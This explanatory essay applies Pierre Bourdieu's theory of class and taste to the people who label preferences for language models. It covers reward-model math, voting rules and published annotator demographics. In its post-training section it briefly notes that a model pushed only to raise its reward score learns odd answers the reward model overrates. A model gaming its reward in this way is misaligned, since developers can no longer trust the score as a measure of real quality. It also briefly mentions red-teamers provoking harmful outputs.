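# Class, taste and human feedback: Bourdieu's sociology applied to the people who label preferences for language models

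## Bourdieu's account of taste and how preference labels train a model

Companies train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, partly on people's judgments of quality. A person reads two answers to the same request and records which is better. This record is called a preference label, someone paid to make such labels is an annotator, and the group whose labels make up one dataset is an annotator pool. From many labels, a model learns which of its possible answers to favour. If the annotators in a pool share a taste in prose, tone or manner, the model can learn that taste along with their judgments of accuracy and usefulness.

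In *Distinction*, the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu (1984) argued that what a society counts as good taste follows the preferences of its dominant class, and that families and schools pass those preferences on while making them look like natural discernment. Bourdieu died in 2002 and wrote about paintings, music, food and furniture, so his theory can suggest what to look for in preference labels but is not evidence about them. "Class" here means position in the social hierarchy. Researchers measure it by occupation, education, income or parents' background, and these measures can give different results, as they do in some of Bourdieu's own figures.

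### How taste comes to follow class

Bourdieu's book, first published in French in 1979, starts from surveys in which people's museum visits, concert-going, reading, and preferences in painting and music were closely tied to their schooling, and less closely to their fathers' occupations. These results fit badly with the idea, which people often hold, that taste is innate. Something in upbringing and education had to produce the differences.

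Part of Bourdieu's explanation is cultural capital, his name for knowledge, manners and credentials that bring social advantage. A child who grows up among books and paintings learns names and references, and becomes at ease talking about them, before starting school. Teachers treat that ease as ability and reward it, the rewards turn into qualifications, and the qualifications lead to well-paid jobs. In his introduction to the 2010 reissue of Bourdieu's book, the cultural sociologist Tony Bennett explains the word "capital": parents can pass culture on to their children, as they can a house, and its owner can convert it into money and back again. Bourdieu also found that qualifications were associated with tastes in jazz and cinema, which schools didn't teach. He inferred that a long education instils a general readiness to take an interest in culture, and that people with degrees are under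 some pressure to live up to them. Among people with equal qualifications, the father's occupation made more difference to tastes in areas further from the most prestigious arts, such as clothes, furniture and cooking.

A person's tastes in different areas tend to be related. Bourdieu explained this by the habitus, the lasting dispositions, formed by upbringing and schooling, through which a person perceives and judges. People use these dispositions without following stated rules, much as they recognise a familiar face without being able to list its features. Because the same dispositions guide choices in every area, someone who likes plain, filling food will probably also want practical furniture and pictures that show something worth seeing. The claim is probabilistic, so individual exceptions do not refute it.

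The book's main contrast is between attention to form and attention to content or use. People who must watch what they spend learn to ask what each thing is for, and they ask the same of art. Bourdieu reported that working-class people expected a picture to serve a purpose, if only to show something agreeable or morally good, and that they wanted stories about characters whose fate they could care about. People who live in relative ease can develop what he called the aesthetic disposition, the habit of looking at how something is made or presented and setting aside what it shows or does. The two habits came into conflict when French television added sophisticated visual effects to its variety shows. A baker in Grenoble complained, "I don't see the point of distorting things." Bourdieu attributed the complaint partly to unfamiliarity, but also to the viewer's wish to take part in the entertainment,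 which formal experiment made harder.

Nothing in this contrast makes one way of looking better than the other, yet only attention to form counts as good taste. Bourdieu's term for the taste that a society treats as simply good is legitimate taste, and he traced its standing to the position of the people who hold it. Museums, galleries and universities sort cultural goods into art and mere entertainment, and schools then grade every child by standards that children from cultivated homes already half know. (Speech follows the same pattern, since schools treat one variety of the language as correct.)

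People outside the dominant class accept the ranking for related reasons. They too go to school, where many learn that poor marks reflect a lack of ability. Those who absorbed culture at home have forgotten learning it, so their ease looks like talent, and others can mistake their own unease for a personal shortcoming. Popular taste also has no comparable institutions that rank things by its own standard. Someone who enjoys a sentimental song usually knows that it ranks low by the official standard. Accepting legitimate taste in this sense means recognising its authority, which a person can do without ever enjoying an opera.

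### The photograph question

Bourdieu's main evidence was a questionnaire survey of 1,217 people. Interviewers questioned 692 of them in 1963, in Paris, Lille and a small provincial town, and the rest in 1967–68. They asked about interior decoration, clothing, singers, cooking, books, films, painting and music. They also noted each respondent's home, dress, hair and manner of speaking, including accent and grammatical mistakes.

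Bourdieu oversampled the middle and upper classes so that he could compare the occupations within them. His sample had 584 middle-class, 467 upper-class and 166 working-class respondents. He left out farmers and farm workers after a trial showed that the questions did not suit them. In that trial, almost all of them still recognised the authority of the official culture that excluded them, which he thought was the most basic thing such questions could reveal about people in their position. But he admitted that a questionnaire like this forces a topic on people who would not otherwise think about it. Someone facing an interviewer with a list of composers may show more deference than they would at home.

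Interviewers named sixteen pieces of music and asked who had composed each. Among people with only a primary-school or basic vocational certificate, 67% could name at most two composers, compared with 7% of those with a university degree or higher. Preferences also differed by occupation. Half of the manual workers put Strauss's *Blue Danube* among their three favourite pieces, while none of the university teachers and artists did.

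A test of knowledge favours the educated almost by definition, so the question about photographs is better evidence about taste. Interviewers named 21 subjects and asked whether a photographer would be more likely to make a beautiful, interesting, meaningless or ugly picture of each. Anyone could answer, and photography carried less prestige than painting, so respondents had less reason to give the answer they thought proper. In a preliminary survey, interviewers showed people real photographs, and they reacted much as others later did to the names alone. The table gives the percentages Bourdieu reported for "beautiful", leaving out people who did not know. Class here means occupation, and the last two columns show two groups within the upper class.

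| Subject | Working class | Middle class | Upper class | Business employers | Teachers and artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset over the sea | 90 | 84 | 64 | 80 | 53 |
| Folk dance | 63 | 52 | 37 | 38 | 23 |
| First communion | 50 | 31 | 18 | 27 | 22 |
| Girl playing with a cat | 56 | 60 | 50 | 47 | 48 |
| Woman breastfeeding | 44 | 55 | 53 | 40 | 53 |
| Bark of a tree | 17 | 32 | 48 | 30 | 54 |

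The sunset, the dance and the communion are pleasant or moving in themselves, and approval of them falls as class rises. Tree bark is unremarkable in itself, so a photograph of it can be beautiful only through the way the photographer treats it. Approval of the bark nearly triples from the working class to the upper class, as Bourdieu's contrast between content and form would suggest. The pattern does not hold for every subject, since the classes differ much less over the girl with the cat and the breastfeeding woman. Their tastes also overlap on the sunset, which nearly two-thirds of the upper class still thought would make a beautiful picture.

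The most famous item is the cabbages, which Bourdieu regarded as the ultimate trivial object. Among working-class people with little schooling, 5% thought that cabbages would make a beautiful photograph, compared with 27% of upper-class people with the most selective degrees. This difference seems to follow education far more than occupation. In Bourdieu's own data, the figure for people with little schooling was also 4% in both the middle and upper classes, although the upper-class group numbered only 25. Bourdieu would answer that education itself depends heavily on the home, which is true, but a gap between graduates and non-graduates still does not by itself show a gap between classes. The same problem applies to annotators, whose education is often easier to find out than their parents' occupations.

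Bourdieu included the butcher's stall as an allusion to Rembrandt and the snake as an allusion to the poet Boileau, so an answer of "beautiful" may sometimes reflect knowledge of art history more than a way of seeing. Even the most highly qualified respondents called the cabbages meaningless more often than beautiful, by 38% to 27%. As Bourdieu acknowledged, the question recorded what people said about imaginary photographs. It could not show how they would look at real ones. The survey is good evidence that judgments of beauty varied with social position in 1960s France, but weaker evidence for the mechanism he proposed.

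### Money, culture and cultural goodwill

The last two columns of the table show a split inside the dominant class. On the sunset and the bark, employers in industry and commerce were closer to the middle class than to teachers and artists. When Bourdieu analysed all the photograph answers together, he found the same opposition within each class, between people with much culture and little money and people with much money and little culture. Music divided them in the same way. The *Blue Danube* was among the favourites of 21.5% of employers but only 10% of primary-school teachers, who ranked well below employers in income and in Bourdieu's class scheme.

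A person's position in his theory therefore depends on both the amount and the kind of capital they have. Legitimate taste is strongest among those whose capital is mainly cultural. Bennett, following Bourdieu, calls professionals and managers the "dominated fraction of the dominant class". They are privileged but rank below the owners of large fortunes, and they depend more than those owners on culture to secure their own position and their children's. "Upper class" is therefore too coarse a label for studying a group of paid judges, since a pool of indebted humanities graduates and a pool of prosperous shop owners might differ from the general population in opposite directions.

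Bourdieu used the term cultural goodwill for the lower middle class's deference to legitimate taste, whose authority they recognise but which they have not mastered. In his account, clerks, technicians and junior managers want to leave working-class taste behind and admire the ease of the cultivated, but they come to culture late and work at it anxiously. One reply offered in his questionnaire, that the respondent loves classical music but does not know much about it, captures the attitude well. People in this position often settle on works that sound like high art but are easy to enjoy. Gershwin's *Rhapsody in Blue* was most popular among technicians, 42% of whom chose it, against 20.5% of manual workers and 12% of university teachers and artists. With cultural goodwill, what people like differs from what they think they ought to like, and a request to pick the "better" of two things does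 not specify which standard to use.

### Objections and replies

Bourdieu expected readers to find the book very French. He granted that the Parisian upper class was unusually arrogant about culture, a legacy of court society, but maintained that class and lifestyle are linked in some form in every stratified society. Bennett judges that research in many countries has qualified the thesis and confirmed its central arguments. He also finds that the book neglects ethnicity, partly because French law kept questions about it out of surveys, gives women little independent role in handing on culture, and exaggerates the distance between the tastes of different classes. The French sociologist Bernard Lahire has made a related criticism of the habitus, showing that most individuals mix high and low tastes and are much less consistent than Bourdieu's portraits of whole classes suggest.

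The best-known challenge came from the United States. In *Changing Highbrow Taste*, Richard Peterson and Roger Kern (1996) compared national surveys from 1982 and 1992. They defined highbrows as people who liked both classical music and opera and named one of them as their favourite, then counted how many less prestigious genres these people also enjoyed. If the elite set itself apart by rejecting popular genres, the count should have been low. Peterson and Kern instead found that highbrows had broader tastes than other people. Those tastes had also widened over the decade, partly because younger highbrows were replacing older ones and partly because highbrows of all ages had changed. They called people with such broad tastes omnivores. On this evidence, American taste no longer divided simply into opera for the top and pop for the bottom, if it ever had.

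Defenders of Bourdieu replied that openness had itself become a mark of distinction, and Peterson and Kern had already partly taken this view when they described a shift in how elites signal their standing. The reply can be tested, because it implies that broad taste should have limits and that those limits should follow class. Bethany Bryson (1996), in *Anything but Heavy Metal*, found such limits in American data. Educated people disliked fewer kinds of music, but the most tolerant listeners still rejected gospel, country, rap and heavy metal, the genres whose fans had the least education. Sam Friedman and Aaron Reeves (2020), in *From Aristocratic to Ordinary*, traced the hobbies that members of the British elite listed in the biographical dictionary *Who's Who* over more than a century. Recent entries mix high culture with everyday pleasures such as pets and family, which Friedman and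 Reeves interpret as a way to seem ordinary while still signalling distinction.

*Distinction* contains an early form of the idea. Bourdieu thought that nothing was more distinguished than the ability to find beauty in common objects, and he described aesthetes who enjoyed Westerns and comic strips for their style while staying detached from the plot. Responses to the first communion in his photograph question may be a small example. Approval of it as a subject fell from 51% among people with little schooling to 7% among university graduates, then rose to 25.5% among holders of the most selective degrees. That last group had only 71 people, so the rise could be due to chance. If the reply is right, however, a class difference may lie less in which things people like than in how they like them, which is harder to detect by counting the genres they like.

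Tak Wing Chan and John Goldthorpe (2007), in *Class and Status*, made a more basic objection, that Bourdieu treated as one two kinds of inequality that have different effects. They followed the German sociologist Max Weber in separating class, which they defined by a person's position in the labour market and at work, from status, which shows in whom people accept as social equals. They measured status by the occupations of people's friends. In British data, class predicted economic security and voting, while cultural consumption was associated with status and education. Bourdieu had combined class and status openly, presenting his model as an attempt to rethink Weber's opposition between them. His later defenders argue that lifestyles confer status because they grow out of unequal amounts and kinds of capital. Some of this is a disagreement about what to call "class". But where Chan and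 Goldthorpe's empirical claim holds, annotators' employment would predict their taste less well than their education and social circle would.

### Two Danish tests

Sociologists in this tradition often reasoned in a circle. They called a taste legitimate because high-status people held it, then reported that high-status people held legitimate tastes. Jæger and Larsen (2024), in *From Metallica to Mozart*, tried to measure the cultural hierarchy separately from who likes what. In autumn 2022, a survey company asked a representative sample of Danish adults about 60 items, ten each from music, food, performing arts, leisure, sport and literature. Respondents rated from 1 to 10 how far they associated each item with people at the bottom or the top of society. The analysis covers 2,697 people.

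Opera and classical music scored around 7 or higher, jazz 6.2, rock and pop 5.4, and heavy metal and rap below 4.5. Among the foods, caviar and oysters scored highest, and chicken nuggets and cheeseburgers lowest. More importantly, Jæger and Larsen found that the order of items within each area stayed very similar when they compared people by education, income, employment, self-rated position in society, sex, age, immigrant origin and urban residence. Graduates did rate the high items higher and the low items lower than non-graduates did. In a further analysis, the 60 items fell into three groups, which the researchers labelled highbrow, middlebrow and lowbrow.

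This is strong evidence that Danes of all classes know the same ranking, but not that they endorse it, and Bourdieu's theory requires both. A bus driver may know that rich people go to the opera and still think it is a waste of an evening. Jæger and Larsen are clear that their question measured the association between an activity and social rank, and could not establish whether respondents thought any activity superior.

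Two years later, in *Dissecting Taste Distinction*, the same researchers studied how people judge others by their tastes (Larsen and Jæger, 2026). They had 5,162 Danish adults read short descriptions of imaginary 38-year-olds. Each description gave a name, an occupation, the father's occupation, a place of residence and one taste in each of the six areas, drawn at random from items of high, middling or low rank. Each participant saw three pairs of descriptions and rated every person from 1 to 11 on social rank, earnings, respectability, cultural sophistication and sociability (whether the person would be fun to talk to at a party). Because the tastes were assigned at random, the researchers could attribute differences in the ratings to the tastes, which Bourdieu could not do with his survey.

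Each additional high-ranking taste raised perceived sophistication by 0.14 points, respectability by 0.07, social rank by 0.06 and earnings by 0.04, but lowered perceived sociability by 0.04. Music and food had the strongest effects. Replacing nuggets or cheeseburgers with caviar or oysters raised perceived social rank by 0.26 points. Replacing heavy metal or rap with opera or classical music raised perceived sophistication by 0.27 points and lowered perceived sociability by 0.18. Participants' reactions did not differ systematically by their own social position.

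These are small shifts on an eleven-point scale. Occupation accounted for over 90% of the explained variation in rank, earnings and respectability, so taste added little to judgments of social standing once people knew someone's occupation. Taste mattered more for impressions of character, accounting for 31% of the explained variation in sophistication and 38% in sociability. High taste lowered ratings of sociability, which also bears on the omnivore debate. Larsen and Jæger suggest that high taste may now seem snobbish, so a mixed profile could make a better impression, but they did not test mixed profiles. The experiment gives some reason to doubt that readers will always prefer the most elevated writing. An answer can seem both cultivated and unfriendly, and a judge's verdict may depend on which quality they have in mind.

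### From preference labels to a trained model

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. In post-training, they adjust it with example answers, human feedback (including preference labels) and other rewards, such as automatic checks on whether a program runs.

Annotators cannot read every answer that a model will ever write, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to stand in for them. It takes a request and an answer and returns a single number, the score. To get scores out of choices between pairs, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answer A has the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), the probability that an annotator chooses A is

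P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives A about 73%, and a two-point lead about 88%. Training starts with a reward model whose scores mean little and adjusts it step by step to make the annotators' choices more probable under the formula. For each label, this means reducing −log P(chosen over rejected), which has no term for who made the choice.

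The language model then writes answers to many requests, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score as the model drifts from its starting point, because a model trained only to raise the score learns to produce odd answers that the reward model overrates. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model on the labels directly. The best-known method, direct preference optimisation, is based on the same Bradley-Terry formula.

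## What the account predicts when annotators are not a cross-section of society

The training loss does not depend on who made each label, so a reward model's scores will lean towards the preferences of whichever part of society supplies most of the annotators.

### How the pool enters the score

Suppose that everyone in a pool judges the same two answers, A and B, and that a share v of them choose A. Training has to settle one number, the gap d between the two scores. If σ(d) is the chance of choosing A that the Bradley-Terry formula predicts from this gap, the average loss per label is

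−v log σ(d) − (1 − v) log(1 − σ(d))

The slope of this loss is σ(d) − v, so the loss is lowest where the predicted chance equals the actual share. Solving for the gap gives

d = log(v / (1 − v))

which is the log-odds of the pooled vote. Now divide the pool into group E, people with a university education, and group L, people without one. If E makes up a share w of the pool, and p_E and p_L are the proportions of each group that choose A, then

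v = w × p_E + (1 − w) × p_L

If 70% of E and 20% of L prefer A to B, A gets 60% of the votes in a pool that is 80% E, and the reward gap is +0.41. In a population that is 40% E, A gets 40% of the votes and the gap is −0.41. The reward model then scores B higher, even though preferences within each group are the same. A and B score equally when E makes up 60% of the pool.

The error in the vote is the difference in E's share between the pool and the population (0.4) multiplied by the difference between the groups' preferences (0.5), or 20 points. A lopsided pool therefore causes no error on questions where the groups agree. Where both groups lean the same way but by different amounts, the pool's make-up changes the size of the gap but not its direction. If 90% of E and 60% of L prefer A, the gap is +1.66 in the pool and +0.94 in the population.

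The size of the gap matters too, because later training can magnify it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for an idealised case, in which training multiplies the language model's initial odds of writing A over B by exp(βd), where d is the gap and β measures how hard training pushes towards high scores. If the odds start even and β is 5, the pool's gap of +0.41, which comes from a 60 to 40 split among annotators, produces a model that writes A 88% of the time. The population's gap produces one that writes A 12% of the time.

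An experiment with real ratings suggests that the effect carries through to trained models. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to requests that touched on gender. They then trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. The paired models for women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants differed by 3.4 to 5.0 percentage points on measures of toxicity or emotional awareness. They chose a subject on which the sexes and political camps were likely to disagree. They also did not collect education, occupation or income, so the study gives no estimate for class.

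### Many answers and the Borda count

Real requests have many possible answers, and often no set of scores can match every pairwise vote. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls anything that affects a label but that the reward model never receives "hidden context". An annotator's class is a clear example. The paper proves that, with hidden context, standard preference learning ranks answers by their Borda counts. The proof assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn evenly from all the answers, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

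The Borda count is a voting rule proposed by Jean-Charles de Borda in the eighteenth century. Each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns a point for every rival ranked below it. An answer's Borda count amounts to the average chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to one of its rivals. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof of the result. At the best-fitting scores, an answer's average predicted chance of winning equals its average share of the actual votes. Raising an answer's score raises its predicted chance against every rival, so the answer with the higher average must have the higher score.

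The rule can produce a winner that most annotators did not rank first. Suppose 60% of the pool belongs to E and the rest to L. Everyone in E ranks an elegant essay first, a clear explanation second and a bare list third, while everyone in L ranks the explanation first, then the list, then the essay. The essay gets 60% of the votes against each rival, so its Borda count is 0.60. The explanation gets 40% against the essay and 100% against the list, so it wins with an average of 0.70. *Differential Voting* (2026) lists this as a known defect of Borda-like scoring: an answer can lose even if it would beat every other in a direct vote. The essay wins here only when E makes up more than two-thirds of the pool.

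An over-represented group's preferences do not automatically prevail. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count rewards answers that many people find acceptable and marks down divisive ones, which critics say favours the bland. A bland style is poor evidence for or against a class skew, since annotator pools of quite different make-up could produce it. However, many developers reduce the votes on each pair to the majority's choice before training. Halpern and colleagues point out that the scores then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. Under that rule, the essay needs only a bare majority to win each contest.

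Neither rule accounts for how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most users prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and each lose one unit of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 20% each gain twenty. The mention raises average benefit by 3.2 units, yet it gets 20% of the votes and a gap of −1.39. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone. Recruiting a representative pool would not solve this problem, because low-income students could be a minority there too.

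### Three questions an annotator might be answering

The derivation takes p_E and p_L as given and assumes that all annotators are answering the same question. Bourdieu disputed that assumption for opinion polls in his lecture *Public Opinion Does Not Exist* (1973). He argued that pollsters who add up answers assume that everyone can have an opinion, that all opinions have equal weight, and that people agree on which questions are worth asking. He advised anyone interpreting a poll to find out what question each group thought it was answering. An annotator told to choose the better answer might be reporting which one they like, which one educated people would approve of, or which one their employer wants. Class could shape the labels in each case, but the predictions would differ.

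Annotators who report their own taste draw on the habitus, or what Bourdieu called in the lecture a "class ethos". His example was a spectator who says after a football match that the game was well played but not very beautiful to watch. Annotators can make similar judgments about a model's answers. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 100 disagreements from each of two datasets and traced many of them to taste in the style of an answer. But Bourdieu's theory requires these differences in taste to correlate with education, occupation or parents' background. Differences unrelated to background average out in a large pool of annotators.

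If they do, wider recruitment will change the labels by the amount the formula gives. The change should be largest for judgments of tone and form, where Bourdieu found the classes furthest apart, and smallest for judgments of whether a sum is correct. Replacing humanities graduates with equally privileged business owners should also change the vote.

If annotators defer to the taste of the dominant class, the account predicts nearly the opposite, that the mix of annotators will have little effect on the labels. Jæger and Larsen found that Danes of all classes know much the same ranking of tastes, so an annotator without a degree can often guess which answer a graduate would approve of. Paid work that someone else will check resembles an examination, which gives the annotator a reason to choose that answer. Suppose 65% of annotators without degrees (group L) choose A for this reason, and 70%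 of graduates (group E) also choose it. Cutting E's share of the annotators from 80% to 40% then moves the vote for A only from 69% to 67%. The labels would still follow the dominant class's taste, but recruiters could not correct this by changing who does the work.

Changing the question might reveal deference. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked people which answer they would prefer to receive. If L's votes reflect deference, that wording should bring them closer to L's own taste and hardly change E's votes. The shift should be greatest among people with middling education, in whom Bourdieu saw the most cultural goodwill. Some deference might remain even with a personal question, since his own respondents gave cultivated answers when asked what they liked. Researchers could check for this by recording which answers people go on to use.

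*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) proposes a related mechanism, in which complex or assertive language leads annotators to think the writer is knowledgeable and the content therefore true. These annotators would be misjudging the facts, whereas a deferring annotator may judge the facts correctly and still choose prose they would not want to read.

Annotators who apply the employer's standard try to predict what the company would choose. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, calls this the extension model, because annotators extend the designers' judgments to cases the designers have no time to consider. He cites OpenAI's researchers, who wrote of an early system that "we are aligning to our preferences". Anthropic's researchers reported that they mostly let annotators interpret helpfulness and harmlessness "as they see fit", which leaves more room for the annotators'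 own taste.

Where annotators apply their employer's standard, wider recruitment should change the labels little, provided that the new annotators learn the same guidelines and pass the same checks. Rewriting the guidelines should change the labels a great deal, and two companies with similar pools but different guidelines should get different labels. Class could still affect the labels through the people who write the guidelines. It could also affect them through hiring, since annotators who already share the designers' judgment are the easiest to train. Coyne observes that, on this model, one would expect annotators to resemble the designers demographically.

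A single dataset may contain all three kinds of label. Coyne argues that instructions such as "helpful, truthful, and harmless" leave annotators unsure whose standard to apply, which may partly explain why they disagree so often. The average across these labels could show a modest class difference even if annotators' own taste strongly guided a minority of the labels.

### Results that would count against the theory

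A defender of Bourdieu can explain either result of wider recruitment, citing class taste if the labels change and deference if they don't. A fair test therefore has to vary both the annotators and the question they are asked. Researchers could recruit people whose education, occupation and parents' occupations they know, and show them pairs of answers matched for accuracy and length. They would ask some people which answer is better and others which they would rather receive.

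If the classes then agreed under both wordings, and the wording made no difference, there would be little for annotators' own taste or deference to explain. The employer's standard could still shape the labels, but that would support Bourdieu only if the guidelines themselves followed the taste of a class. It would also count against the account if less-educated people cared more about form, or if class differences were as large on arithmetic as on tone. If parents' background made no difference among people with equal qualifications, the labels would not support his claim that taste is passed down in the home, though schooling might still matter.

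*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports a result of roughly the first kind. Its 550 raters, mostly in the United States and Britain, chose between actions that did or did not display a given trait, and their choices were similar across all the age and gender groups recorded. The study did not compare raters by class.

### Rival explanations

Even a clear difference between graduates' labels and other people's might reflect graduates' greater knowledge rather than class taste. If graduates reject an answer because it contains an error that others miss, their over-representation improves the labels, and Coyne accepts that developers who want evidence about facts should choose annotators for their expertise. A difference caused by expertise should appear mainly within a person's own field and disappear when both answers are equally accurate. The two explanations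 are much harder to separate when annotators judge the quality of prose, because no answer key exists and schools teach both the skill and the taste.

Some preferences may be common to all classes. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators comparing two outputs chose the one designed to be better 66.9% of the time. The researchers estimate that about 66% of that advantage over chance was associated with length, though the estimate depends on an assumption about the effect of length. A preference for long answers raises both p_E and p_L, so it can give a model a noticeable style without any class skew. Length might also matter more to some classes than others, perhaps because a long answer looks learned. Researchers would have to compare the groups on pairs of equal length to find out.

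Random error is also large. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged the same pairs twice, three days apart. They chose the same answer 73.9% of the time when they had first called it much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it only slightly better. If errors are equally likely in either direction, they move a vote towards 50% without reversing it, so they are more likely to hide a class difference than to create one, except in small samples.

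The result changes if one group guesses more than the other. Bourdieu noted in his lecture that less-educated people more often gave no reply to poll questions that required knowledge. Annotators who must choose don't have that option. If group L picked at random in the earlier example, A would get 58% of the votes even in the representative population, and the minority preference, E's, would prevail.

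*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes an annotator who rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In a separate set of harm ratings, the less consistent half of the annotators rated content as less harmful by about 13 points out of 100, so the inconsistency was not random in direction. Yet the annotators' demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in consistency, which is some evidence against the idea that one social group does most of the guessing, at least in judgments of harm.

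A reward model may favour a certain register before any annotator starts work, because developers usually build it from a pretrained language model. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026), a study of content moderation, found that models' judgments were systematically distant from those of annotators from sub-Saharan Africa, although they were the largest group in the pool, with 169 people. Models from different companies gave almost identical results, which the researchers take as a sign that the bias may come from pretraining. Similar post-training methods could also explain this, and the study compared regions rather than classes. But if the bias does come from pretraining, much of the skew could remain even with a perfectly representative pool of annotators.

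## Who the annotators are and how they are chosen

The formula for a lopsided vote depends on each social group's share of the labels, and companies have rarely published enough to calculate those shares. The fullest accounts date from 2022, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still described their annotators in research papers.

### OpenAI's forty contractors

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, which OpenAI built with much the same method it later used for ChatGPT. The researchers hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, which supplies annotators. A contractor ranked between four and nine answers to each request, and ranking nine answers added 36 preference labels to the data, one for each pair. To save money, the researchers had only one contractor judge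 most comparisons, so the data do not show which of those judgments other contractors would have disputed.

Applicants had to pass a screening. The researchers labelled some texts as sensitive or harmless and ranked some answers by overall quality, then measured how often each applicant agreed with them. Applicants also wrote replies to delicate requests, and the researchers marked each reply from 1 to 7. Finally, applicants listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. This question was a substitute for hiring by demographic group, which OpenAI could not legally do. The soft cutoffs were 75% agreement and a mark of 6.

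The researchers wanted annotators who would notice harm and respect the preferences of different groups. But the ranking test also covered general quality, so an applicant who liked warmer or plainer answers than the researchers did could lose marks without getting any facts wrong.

Nineteen contractors answered a voluntary survey. About four were Filipino (22%), four Bangladeshi (22%) and three American (17%). Seventeen had a university degree, including seven with a master's, and about three-quarters were under 35. More than half of the pool did not reply, and the published results do not cover income, earlier occupation or parents' background.

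OpenAI's own staff also influenced the labels by writing the instructions and settling difficult cases in a shared chat room. In the instructions for the final evaluation, they asked for clear language and told contractors to mark down rambling answers. Contractors were to decide borderline cases by asking which answer they would rather receive from an assistant who was trying to help them. They therefore applied OpenAI's standard to most answers and their own preferences to the closest calls.

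Contractors who had passed OpenAI's screening agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Those hired from the same suppliers without screening agreed 77.3% of the time. If the screening had mainly selected people who think alike, the screened group should have agreed more often. This is weak evidence against that explanation, because the two groups may have judged different answers and the screening test rewarded agreement with the researchers, not with other contractors.

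The unscreened group also preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate as the screened group. GPT-3 often failed to follow the request at all, so people with different tastes could have agreed that InstructGPT was better. In a stricter test, Ouyang and colleagues divided the screened contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted 72.4% of choices by contractors in the training groups and 69.6% of choices by the group left out. So no group's preferences were very unusual, but the researchers did not divide people by education or nationality, and everyone had passed the same screening.

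### Anthropic's test of good writing

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic selected people by how they wrote. They guessed that people who wrote well and had more interesting conversations with the model would also judge its answers better. They recruited Americans through Upwork and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. After finding that roughly 20 people on Mechanical Turk had produced about 80% of the data, they reviewed those people's conversations, mainly for "sophistication and variation". The best joined a group of around 30 "select" workers, who received the most important tasks.

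Selecting annotators by their writing comes close to testing for cultural capital, since schools reward sophisticated prose. Bai and colleagues chose this method partly because they found such writing easy to judge by intuition, which is also how the habitus works in Bourdieu's account. They found little support for the possibility that the test improved the labels by selecting careful readers. When workers reviewed one another's conversations, their performance as reviewers matched the researchers' opinion of their writing poorly, although the measures were noisy.

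Anthropic did not screen these workers for agreement with its researchers. A later check on about 320 examples found that the two groups agreed about 63% of the time. The researchers had also tried workers from other countries but thought their data was considerably worse. They based this judgment on spot-checks rather than a systematic study, so differences in English style may have affected it.

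*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) gives more detail on Anthropic's wider pool, 324 Americans who tried to provoke the model into harmful answers and chose the worse of two replies. Google published similar figures in *LaMDA* (2022) for the people who judged its chatbot's safety, and acknowledged that they might not be representative of its users. The table compares the pools by education, in per cent. Rows may add up to less than 100 because some people declined to answer or chose "other".

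| Pool | People covered | No degree | College degree | Graduate degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, InstructGPT | 19 of about 40 | 10.5 | 52.6 | 36.8 |
| Anthropic, wider pool | 115 of 324 | 34.8 | 53.9 | 10.4 |
| Anthropic, select workers | 28 of about 30 | 17.9 | 57.1 | 14.3 |
| Google, LaMDA safety ratings | 116 | 23 | 50 | 27 |

Google's middle column includes two-year associate degrees. Anthropic's select workers were more likely than its wider pool to have a degree, as one would expect if the writing test favoured educated people, but with only 28 people the difference could be due to chance.

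About 64% of Anthropic's wider pool had a degree, compared with a census figure of 32.9% for the United States. If graduates and non-graduates differed by 20 percentage points in how often they chose one answer over another, this surplus of graduates would shift the vote by about 6 points, enough to reverse the result only on fairly close questions.

The calculation assumes that everyone supplied the same number of labels, but about 50 people made around 80% of the attempts to provoke the model. Anthropic collected the survey anonymously, so its researchers could not work out what share of the labels came from graduates or whether graduates chose differently.

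### From crowdworkers to credentialed experts

*A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that annotators are generally expected to have a good education and excellent English. DeepMind had already set stricter requirements for its chatbot Sparrow, accepting only native English speakers in Britain with at least an undergraduate-level qualification. As models improved, fewer people could tell a good answer from a bad one in medicine, law or programming. Developers turned to companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, which recruit and test professionals and sell their work to AI laboratories.

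In September 2025, Business Insider reported that Elon Musk's xAI had dismissed about 500 generalist annotators and planned to expand its team of specialists tenfold. A month later, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write requests and build financial models. That autumn, Mercor said it had over 30,000 contractors, who earned more than $85 an hour on average.

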